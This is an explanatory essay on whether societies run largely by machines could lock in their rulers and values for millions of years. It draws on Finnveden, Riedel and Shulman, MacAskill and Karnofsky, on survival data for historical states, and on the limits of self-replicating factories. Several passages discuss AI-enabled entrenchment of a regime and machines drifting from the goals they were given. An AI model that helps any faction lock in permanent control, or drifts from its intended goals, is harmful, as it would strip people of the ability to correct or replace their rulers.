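# Lock-in and the long-run stability of societies run largely by machines

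## What a machine-run society is and what lock-in means

A machine-run society is one in which machines do most of the production and most of the work of governing, whether or not humans set its aims. None exists yet. In one version, robots sow and harvest grain, and driverless trucks take it to mills that have no staff. Factories make spare parts for the robots, and other robots install them. Machine patrols arrest people accused of theft, and a computer program judges them. The machines may operate under an elected parliament, a single ruler, or only a written constitution that they have orders to enforce. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked how long such a society could last, whether for centuries or for millions of years, and whether its rulers and values would last with it.

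The machinery, the regime and the values of a machine-run society can each persist while another changes. The machinery is the farms, factories, power stations and computers; the regime is whoever or whatever directs them; the values are the goals the regime pursues. A colonel who steals the command codes keeps the machinery, replaces the regime and probably changes the values. A parliament that abolishes prisons changes the values but keeps the machinery and the regime. Values can also outlive the rest, as the philosopher William MacAskill illustrates in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived for about 250 years in modified but recognizable form, while every officeholder and nearly every tool of government has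 changed. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of any particular ruler or regime.

### From the singleton to "AGI and Lock-in"

Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines were evolving towards supremacy over people, and E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagined humans in underground cells who depend on a machine that nobody knows how to mend any more. The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. A singleton could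 be as varied internally as a liberal democracy. Bostrom added that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging, but his short note did not explain how that security would hold for a million years.

The physicist Jess Riedel supplied part of the missing mechanism in the informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* reports Riedel's argument that digital error correction could make a society extremely stable, because the society could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo any change. Karnofsky had relied on the idea in a series of essays on why this century may matter more than any other. He called his treatment of it "hand-wavy" and listed lock-in among the weakest points of the series.

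*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which came a year after the notes, makes the case most fully. It grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel.

### What the 2022 paper claims

The whole case is conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. It doesn't need superintelligence. Nor does it require that stability be possible on the day AGI arrives, since developers might need more time to build AI with the right stabilizing properties. Given AGI, Finnveden and colleagues claim that:

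1. It will be possible to store very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future with no loss of information.
2. With enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions (organizations whose essential tasks AGI systems do) that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stops them or the values themselves call for an end.
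3. Such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if the great majority of the world's powers, economic and military, agreed to create it and armed it well enough to defend itself.

The claim about millions of years describes what the world could do if it had settled on the project. The world's great powers have never agreed to anything of the kind, and the three authors regard coordination as a larger obstacle than cost.

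They place it among five pictures of the long-run future:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- **B.** Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and shape it for maximal reproduction.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- **D.** What intelligent beings will do over the following thousand years will never become predictable.
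- **E.** A civilization could hold many of its features steady for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that the long run depends on what happens early on.

Under A, B and C, the future is already more or less settled, while under D it never settles. Finnveden and colleagues defend E. They think D is unlikely, but they accept that someone could reasonably argue for the outcome in A, B or C, because E is only a claim about what is possible. For example, a civilization might be able to fix its values in place, choose not to, and drift into B.

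They are confident that values could be stored, and that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could defend its dominance if it tried to. They are less sure that the machines' goals would stay the same. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Periods of billions or trillions of years involve space travel, possible alien civilizations and physical events that nobody has studied for long enough to predict. They think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be feasible, setting aside alien contact, and give at least 20% as a more robust lower bound.

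That 20% is the probability that somebody could build such a society. It doesn't measure how likely any actual society is to last. It is a judgement about a chain of arguments that no experiment has tested, and the step about goals is the most likely to lower it.

### Three definitions of lock-in

In this literature, stability means a high probability that a given feature of a society will persist for a very long time, but lock-in is harder to define.

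The philosopher Toby Ord used "lock-in" for a condition in which key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues say a feature becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. In value lock-in, that feature is the values of all the actors that have power. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have gone otherwise and that lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime. He adds that the effect must predictably change how good the future is, in answer to people who think that all our influence eventually fades.

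Suppose a dictator with an unbreakable grip on power could free the prisoners tomorrow but never will. Change is almost impossible for the subjects, though the dictator could make it with one signature. Whether this is lock-in under Ord's wording, which requires change to be almost impossible, depends on whose options count, and Finnveden and colleagues rejected the wording for this reason. Artificial servants built to dislike certain changes make the problem harder, because it is unclear whether a servant that could act, but has no wish to, has the option. The case clearly counts if lock-in is defined as a fall in uncertainty, since many outcomes were plausible before the takeover and few are after it. It also counts if lock-in is defined as persistent path-dependence, provided that somebody else could easily have won. In work published by Forethought, MacAskill holds that rulers like this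 are among the central cases the word should cover.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that the uncertainty definition groups the dictator with a society that has reflected on its values for a very long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to a new argument. Most people would want a word that distinguishes the two.

A definition of lock-in that requires one fixed state would miss a society stuck in boom and bust, because its output, employment and governments keep changing, even if the cycle itself runs for a million years. All three definitions can count such a society as locked in, but only if the feature under discussion is the cycle. If the feature is the unemployment rate, the society doesn't look locked in at all. The question "is it locked in?" is therefore incomplete until someone names the feature, and two people can disagree about a society simply because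 they have different features in mind. In a related case from MacAskill, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives might greatly change the long-run outcome, even if the winner's form of government then changes beyond recognition. Under the uncertainty definition, that can be lock-in even though the regime has very little stability.

Human extinction counts as lock-in under every definition if the feature in question is whether humans exist. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) lists it beside unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as a way for humanity to get locked into a bad set of futures. But MacAskill points out that extinction might not end civilization permanently. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of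 years that the Earth has left. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If we take 50% for each, the chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, though he offers these estimates as guesses. In a machine-run society, civilization might continue without interruption, because the machines could go on farming, manufacturing and governing after the last human had died, perhaps under the same regime.

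The uncertainty definition works best of the three in these cases. MacAskill calls it the best he knows, and treats lock-in as little more than a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

### The hazard rate

To say how stable something is, one needs a number. The usual one is the hazard rate, *h*: the chance per year that something which has lasted until now comes to an end. A regime with a hazard of *h* gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* years with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. For small *h* that is very close to

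S(T) = exp(−hT)

where S(T) is the probability of surviving for *T* years.

A hazard of 1% a year sounds modest, and gives an expected life of a century. Over 1,000 years it leaves exp(−10), about 0.005%, or one chance in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *hT* has to equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the hazard has to be near 7 in 10 million per year. That is a very small budget, and every way of ending has to fit inside it, because separate hazards add up. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. Spread evenly, that is one in a million per year, which already breaks the budget before anyone has started a war or a coup. (The estimate is for biological humans, and a society of machines might do better.)

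The formula makes three assumptions, each of which can be badly wrong: the hazard stays constant, someone knows its value, and one clear event counts as the end.

The last one fails because the machinery, the regime and the values each have their own risk of ending. We can't work out how often power stations stop for good from how often governments fall.

Uncertainty about the hazard can greatly change a long-run forecast. Suppose there is an even chance that a regime's hazard is 1% a year and an even chance that it is 1 in 10 million. The chance that the regime lasts a million years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hazard is the lower one. Putting the average hazard, about 0.5%, into the formula would wrongly give a chance of essentially zero. So even a modest probability that extreme stability is feasible can largely determine a forecast for the very long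 run, provided that somebody builds a regime that stable.

The assumption of a constant hazard may also be wrong. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years and uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues make the same point, that an institution need not secure all its stability at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 10% chance of falling in each period, where the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen periods cover more than a million years, and the government survives them all with probability 0.9^17, or about 17%. If the chance of falling also halves from one period to the next, the probability of *never* falling is about 81%. A high hazard in the early years therefore doesn't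 rule out a very long life, though the example doesn't show that a real government could keep doubling its horizon.

### Could, will and should

Finnveden and colleagues focus almost entirely on whether a society *could* last a million years, rather than whether anyone will or should build one. They concede that almost no humans may want an institution whose goal they could never revise.

Finnveden and colleagues give one argument about likelihood, which Karnofsky also gives. A society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to enter it, and once it does, it doesn't get out. If the chance of entering is a constant 0.1% a year, the hazard formula gives a probability of 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, that the society will have entered within 1,000 years, and the probability climbs towards certainty after that. The assumption of a constant rate is again the weakness, since people might make entry rarer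 and rarer. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world in which lock-in had become permanently very unlikely would already have stabilized something. That seems right, but it saves the conclusion by weakening it, because a lasting ban on dictatorship would then count as lock-in.

The same example shows why lock-in being possible does not make it good or bad. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Permanent protection of basic rights might be very good, and so might an institution that resists all change except through voting or moral reflection. But according to Finnveden and colleagues, building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in a narrower set of values. Machines that reliably stop anyone from abolishing elections would need much the same engineering as machines that reliably prevent elections.

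## Why states and institutions have ended so far

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending must average no more than about 7 in 10 million per year. States have ended at several thousand times that rate. Their record is the main evidence against very long stability, and anyone who expects a machine-run society to last longer has to explain which causes of failure the machines would remove.

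### How long states have lasted

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study patients, and engineers use it to study machine parts. They work out the hazard, or risk of ending, at each age from the lifespans of a large group. If the hazard never changes, the lifespans follow an exponential distribution, and a state that has stood for 200 years is as likely to fall next year as one founded last year. A hazard that rises with age indicates aging. In humans, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

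*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifespans of empires follow an exponential distribution, meaning that an empire's risk of ending does not change with age. The sample covered 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, with a mean lifespan of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. That mean implies about a 0.45% chance of ending each year and roughly a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) used a much larger database and also found an exponential distribution, with a typical time-scale of 300 years. On that figure, between 3% and 4% of empires would last 1,000 years.

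Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The vulnerability of aging states* that states age. They analyzed 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 in the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), and then 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the team, wrote in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the risk stayed high after that. The pattern held when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or fight over the succession.

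Nobody has settled why the results differ. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, objects that Arbesman stopped at 600 CE and missed some earlier empires, but that doesn't explain Ciliberti's result. Some of the apparent aging could come from how databases select states. MOROS counts a polity as a state only if its authority could function without its ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died might therefore be excluded, and omitting early failures makes young states look safer than they were.

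None of these three studies found a hazard that falls with age, and for the very long run that agreement matters more than this dispute. A government that had reached "lock-in escape velocity" would get safer the longer it ruled, so its hazard would fall. A minority of extremely stable states would also make the average hazard fall with age, because the fragile states would end early. Kemp does mention an analysis of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power-law distribution of lifespans, which implies a falling hazard, but 22 dynasties from one country are thin evidence. The larger samples could also be missing a few extremely stable states. As Andrew Curry explains in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the research looked at premodern societies because nobody can measure how long a society lasted until it has ended. But no state of 2000 BC still exists, so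 the samples can't be missing many.

### What lasted in the oldest institutions

A database can record a quite mild event as the end of a state. Kemp's dates follow the consensus of historians, so an entry in MOROS may end with the collapse of a whole society, with Rome's change from republic to empire, or with a coup that put a new family on the Chinese throne. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, also describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Either way, the survival curves describe regimes and give much less information about values. Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, yet for most of the time between the seventh century and 1905, the imperial examinations tested would-be officials on the Confucian classics.

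Some institutions have lasted far longer than 300 years, though different things have persisted in each:

- **The Catholic Church** lost the Papal States to Italy in 1870 and carried on with the same hierarchy and most of the same doctrine. Its values have moved all the same. In 1965 it endorsed religious freedom, which Pius IX had condemned a century earlier.
- **Saint Catherine's monastery** in Sinai has housed monks since the sixth century, and its founders would probably recognize the worship there. This is the best case of the four for values.
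- **Old firms** often keep little except a name. Kongō Gumi built Japanese temples from the year 578, by its own account, until debt forced it to sell out to a larger builder in 2006. The Swedish company Stora mined copper in the Middle Ages, and its successor sells packaging.
- **The Japanese imperial family** has kept its throne for well over a thousand years, but shoguns held the real power for much of that time, and the postwar constitution gives the emperor none.

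These examples invite survivorship bias, which is judging a whole group by its surviving members. At a hazard of 1% a year, one organization in 22,000 lasts 1,000 years by chance. Among 22,000 firms, we should therefore expect one to last that long, even if none is unusually durable. To learn something from Kongō Gumi's survival, we would need to know how many other temple builders started and closed. Looking only at surviving monasteries also makes monasteries seem more durable than they were, since Henry VIII shut all the English ones within about five years. Omissions can also make states look shorter-lived than they were. Kemp left 30 polities out of MOROS because their dates or statehood were too uncertain, including Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted about 1,100 years on the usual dating.

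The monastery is perhaps the human institution most like an AGI-based one. It has a written rule, admits only recruits who accept it, and trains them for years before they have any say. Whoever builds the machines would have much more control over their character than any abbot has over a novice's.

### What automation would remove and what it would leave

Finnveden and colleagues list four overlapping reasons why states have failed in the past: foreign intervention, aging and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They don't claim that the list is complete.

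**Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. Automation alone does not protect a state from outside influence, because its neighbours can automate too. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a political remedy, a world government, which would leave no outsiders. They add that a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether one will form.

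Karnofsky also treats competition between societies as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. He thinks it might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of research, if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

**Aging and death.** Every ruler dies, and their successor may have different goals. Automation could remove this cause of change almost completely. Machines don't age, and a ruling system with copies in many places would survive accidents and assassination attempts. It is less clear how much stability this would add. Caplan held that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating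 that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

Sandberg and Caplan could both be right. Sandberg's figure is an average over dictators, and such a small gain implies that most of them lose power in some other way before they die of old age. Chinese emperors fit this pattern. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. If old age had been the main cause, the rate would have risen as a reign went on. Caplan was writing about two parties that had already crushed nearly every rival, so the leader's death was one of the few remaining chances for change.

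How much a cure for aging would prolong a dictator's rule depends on the other threats to it. In an invented example, a dictator would die of old age after 30 years in office. If coups and wars carry a hazard of 10% a year, he can expect 9.5 years in power, and the cure raises that to 10. If they carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, the cure raises his expected rule from just under 30 years to 1,000. Sandberg's figure of four years is therefore a poor guide to a machine-run regime that has dealt with its other threats.

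An immortal ruler could still change their mind, and new generations would still replace old ones unless ordinary people stopped dying too. Karnofsky suggests that if they did, a territory would soon fill up, leaving no room for a new generation.

**Technological and social change.** Agriculture led people to live in larger, denser groups, which favored hierarchy, so values that accepted hierarchy probably spread. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such upheavals must end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people or machines have invented every major technology. MacAskill adds in his Forethought essay that upheavals should become rarer well before then, as fewer inventions remain to be discovered.

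That seems right if a society ever reaches technological maturity, but the society would have trouble knowing that it had. A thousand years without a major invention could mean that nothing is left to find, or that the next discovery is very hard. Maturity also wouldn't rule out new religions or political movements, unless "technology" covers every idea that people could organize around. The period before maturity may also be turbulent, because AGI could pack centuries of invention into a few decades.

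Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant coalition could be secure long before technology matures. If it could make as many loyal machines as it liked, no invention would favor a powerless group's values strongly enough for that group to overtake it. This argument is more convincing for weapons than for inventions that spread ideas, such as the printing press. Much of Protestantism's spread came when German princes who already held power converted to it, and the members of a coalition with an unbeatable army can adopt new values in the same way.

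**Internal rebellion.** Some revolts succeed because soldiers, police or officials join in or stand aside. Others defeat a regime whose supporters stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that machines with the regime's goals would prevent revolts that need help from inside, and that a regime with a large enough advantage in power would defeat the rest. The people who command the machines could still turn on one another, and the machines might not have the goals their builders intended.

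### From past upheaval to future upheaval

MacAskill argues in his essay that constant change throughout history doesn't prove that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a single slot.

The roulette analogy defeats the claim that flux *must* go on, but it gives no reason to expect a stop. We know that a roulette ball will settle because we understand friction and can watch the ball slow down, whereas technological change has, if anything, sped up over the last few centuries. MacAskill's argument therefore depends mainly on the reasons he gives separately. Rulers so far have died, have had little control over what the next generation believes, and have had no way to build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes afterwards. He expects new technology to remove all of these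 limits, perhaps quite suddenly, after AGI has quickly produced many of the relevant inventions.

Karnofsky, who listed lock-in among the weak points of his own case, is more tentative. He adds some causes of change to the four that Finnveden and colleagues list. Governments have never been able to watch everything that happens under them, droughts and shortages have upset their plans, and most modern governments are trying to improve things, which means changing them. He thinks technology could weaken all of these causes, partly because a very advanced society might run out of improvements to make.

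Three kinds of long-run future then seem possible to him. Governments might make permanent whatever features of society they liked. Military competition might go on forever and predictably fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings. Or the future might stay open, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way. He says he is far from confident in any of this. He also thinks most of his larger argument would hold without it, because even if nothing can be locked in, this century could be the last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something else.

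### New causes of failure

Even if automation removed all four historical causes, rarer ones could remain. The hazard of Arbesman's empires, 0.45% a year, would have to fall by a factor of about 6,500 to fit the budget for a million years. A cause behind one in 6,500 past endings would use up that budget alone if it struck a machine-run society at the same rate. A database of 324 states would have only about a 5% chance of containing an example, so historians can't produce a complete enough list of causes, however carefully they study the past.

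Machines might also make political change happen faster. Finnveden and colleagues observe that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and invention, and that faster thinking would speed up both. If a society of machines went through 100 years' worth of politics in each calendar year, and had the same risk of ending in each of those 100 years as an ancient empire, it would last 2.2 calendar years on average. They think rulers would therefore invest in stability early, which is plausible, but those investments would have to work very well.

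Slow internal weakening is harder to place among the four causes. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, inequality, growing complexity and extractive institutions might weaken states over a couple of centuries. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, told Washington State University that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on the condition of the society they hit. If so, a weakened state that keeps out one invader may still fall to the next shock.

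Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turned one kind of weakening into a pair of equations and fitted them to the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany:

dx/dt = x(r − Ω)

dΩ/dt = αΩ

Here *x* is the empire's territory and *r* is its natural rate of expansion. Ω is the burden of administration and coordination, which grows at the rate α whatever happens to the territory. Once Ω exceeds *r*, the empire shrinks. For Britain, the fitted α is about 7% a year. Roman and colleagues checked this against the growth of the Colonial Service, which went from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or roughly 5% to 7% a year.

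The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The equations always produce a fall when α is positive, and Roman and colleagues chose only empires that had fallen. They also smoothed out some sudden losses that they judged to be probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil declared independence in 1822. In Ciliberti's model, empires collapse suddenly while still close to their average size.

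If the mechanism is real, though, a machine-run society would have to stop the burden from growing at all, because cheap administration wouldn't be enough to save it. Software that did the clerks' work at a tenth of the cost would cut Ω tenfold, but with growth of 7% a year the burden would return to its old level in 33 years. After a thousandfold cut, that would take about a century.

Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, found some hope in past societies that survived their crises and lasted much longer, but he said they had to reinvent themselves to do it. This could make a particular set of values hard to preserve, because the changes a society needs to survive may be the ones its founders wanted to forbid.

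Automation also adds a danger that premodern states didn't have. Kemp noted in his BBC article that when one of those states collapsed, many of its communities survived and some even prospered. People went on growing food and raising children without the state. Robots can't be replaced without working factories, mines and power stations, so a fault in the supply of spare parts could bring down the machinery and the regime together.

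## Whether automated production can keep itself going

When the motor of a farm robot burns out, something has to make a new one. Excavators dig copper and iron ore, furnaces refine them, machine tools shape the metal, and assembly robots wind the coils and fit the bearings. A chip plant supplies the controller, and power stations power all of it. This equipment wears out too, so the system also has to replace it and the machines that make it. Today people do the steps that aren't automated, such as freeing a jammed conveyor or ordering a seal from another country. A machine-run society could keep some human technicians, but then its production would last only as long as they were available and willing to work.

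### The missing 1%

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. A system with 99% closure sounds nearly independent, but the missing 1% gives it a deadline. Let *M* be the mass of the machinery, *w* the fraction of it that wears out each year, and *v* the fraction of the replacement mass that the system can't make. A stockpile of *S* tons then lasts *T* years:

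T = S / (v × w × M)

Suppose the machinery weighs 100,000 tons and a tenth of it wears out each year. The system makes 9,900 tons of replacements and takes the other 100 tons, mostly chips and bearings, from a warehouse. If the warehouse holds 5,000 tons, it will be empty in 50 years. A million-year supply would weigh 100 million tons, a thousand times as much as the machinery, and much of it would corrode or dry out in storage. After the warehouse emptied, robots could keep production going for a time by stripping broken machines for parts, but the number of working machines would fall.

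Growth would use up the stockpile much sooner. If the same system doubled in size every year, it would need chips and bearings for 100,000 tons of new machinery in the first year and 200,000 tons in the second, and the 50-year stockpile would run out in the third.

### Machines that copy themselves

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann found a way around an old argument that no machine could reach full closure even in principle. According to that argument, a machine needs a complete description of itself to build a copy, and that description must include a description of the description, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains his solution. Von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has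 built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine first follows the instructions on it and then copies them.

Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for a simpler world, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. This answers the logical objection but not the practical one, because his first machine is supplied with its parts, which are already quite complicated. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) has the same gap. It describes an unbuilt design for small machines of about 120 blocks each that could copy themselves using five types of block, but the design starts from finished blocks.

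In 1980, a team at a NASA summer study designed a "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself from lunar soil in a year. It would weigh 100 tons, draw 1.7 megawatts from a canopy of solar cells, and spread out to 120 meters across. Robots would strip-mine the soil, a chemical plant would separate out the elements, and other machines would cast and laser-cut the parts and assemble them. The team called its numbers crude estimates and gave a range of about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts for the power requirement.

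Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had expected closure of 90% to 96%. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that the lunar team aimed for 100% of materials, parts and energy, with a chip plant on site, though people on Earth might still supply some of the instructions. Their book puts the chip plant at 7 tons, while a table in the lunar study puts it at 3. Both figures look very optimistic now, since one of today's most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, weighs more than the whole seed. The factory could use much cruder chips, but its computers would then be cruder as well.

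NASA's team also calculated why the last few percent are so expensive. Lunar soil contains plenty of iron and aluminum but very little of some other elements, so a factory that needs a rare element has to process far more soil to get it. The team compared three possible recipes for the machinery:

| Recipe for the machinery | Elements needed | Soil per kg of machinery at full closure |
|---|---|---|
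| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry as a whole | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three recipes reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil. A designer can therefore make closure much easier by giving up rare elements, with some loss of performance.

Each part that the factory can't make requires a new machine, which may need other parts the factory can't make, which require more machines. According to the study, this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part to make it. If the average is 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and stops; at 0.99 it grows to 100,000, and at 1 it never stops growing. The world's industry as a whole, with human workers, makes all its own machines, so full closure is possible at that scale. The smallest machine economy that could achieve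 this was unknown in 1980 and remains unknown.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed reaching closure in stages. Their plan would land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones, which would gradually improve until they could make lithography machines and then chips. The plan has to end in full closure because, even though chips are light, an exponentially growing industry would soon need more of them than anyone could afford to launch. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that their model is very rough. It also assumes that robots will learn to build lithography machines as easily as people do.

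### How much of the loop machines can do now

Automation has moved faster in software than in any other part of the economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. One reason software is ahead is that a program can test another program in seconds, at almost no cost, whereas a bearing has to run for months before anyone knows how it wears. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly expects AI to speed up research in mathematics and computer science much more than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

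Robots are becoming cheap, but they aren't yet very useful outside specialized jobs. Binder puts the price of a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree at about $13,500, and says current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Manufacturers make humanoids by the thousands or tens of thousands. Some factories also run unattended. For many years, robots at the Japanese company FANUC have built other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on the floor, but people deliver the materials, repair the line and run the power grid.

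In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone close to full closure, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thought it plausible within 5 to 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra gives it a more than 50% chance of happening within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

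Much of their disagreement is about whether robots are held back mainly by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks it is software, which is improving quickly. Lee points to hands, batteries and above all repairs, since a robot that has to go back to the factory every week can't replace a human body that works for decades and heals its own cuts. Repairs matter even more in a society without human mechanics. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of another robot's time, a fifth of all robot work goes on repairs. If each repair takes more than 100 hours, the robots can't keep up even if they do nothing else.

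Chips are probably the hardest part of self-sustaining automated production. Lee suggests that if every employee of the world's chip plants vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on it, and that sufficiently capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply seems right for chip plants, where the profits are huge, but weaker for their thousands of obscure suppliers, and a missing chemical can stop production just as a missing lithography machine can. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the many varied jobs involved, while Lee expects such jobs to need people for a long time, for example at a mine in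 Chile or up a telephone pole.

Binder used government tables of what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself with today's methods if AI could do all human work. He found that physical output would double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything. Reaching that rate would take time, and he expects electricity generation to need about four years for its first doubling. He doesn't think current AI is close to doing all human work, having tried and failed to automate his own job.

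This calculation includes wear, so it bears on survival as well as growth. In one of Binder's central cases in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the economy grows at 0.788 a year after replacing worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the equipment wore out annually, replacing it would take 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.788), or about a ninth, of the economy's capacity to build, which leaves a large margin. But the tables divide the whole economy into about 400 sectors and measure them in dollars, so a sector total could easily obscure one irreplaceable part. When a reader objected that advanced chips might be a bottleneck, Binder doubted it but acknowledged that the problem could be hidden within a larger sector.

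### Ways the loop could fail

Ores get worse as miners use up the best deposits. Binder estimates that after several doublings of the economy, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton. This would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out, but other energy sources could replace it. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) distinguishes hard limits, set by physics, from soft ones, such as deposits that are difficult to reach. Most ore depletion in the next few centuries would be a soft limit.

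Over a million years, however, even an economy that doesn't grow could exhaust its copper deposits. If it recycled its copper every 30 years and lost 1% each time, it would need more than 300 times its working stock, far more than known deposits hold. The lost copper would still exist, but scattered through dumps, soil and seawater. Extracting metals from common rock takes enormous effort. One of Binder's readers calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver that way would cost more than the entire economy. A very long-lived machine economy would probably have to design its machines around common elements, as the lunar team did.

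**Aging software.** The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that large software systems "rot". Programmers keep adapting them to new conditions, each change relies on earlier ones, and eventually any further change breaks something. Companies then often find it cheaper to start again. Hanson expected minds that run on computers to similarly become less flexible with experience. Code that nobody changes doesn't rot, but it needs hardware that behaves exactly as the old hardware did, so a society that froze its software would have to keep making the same chips forever.

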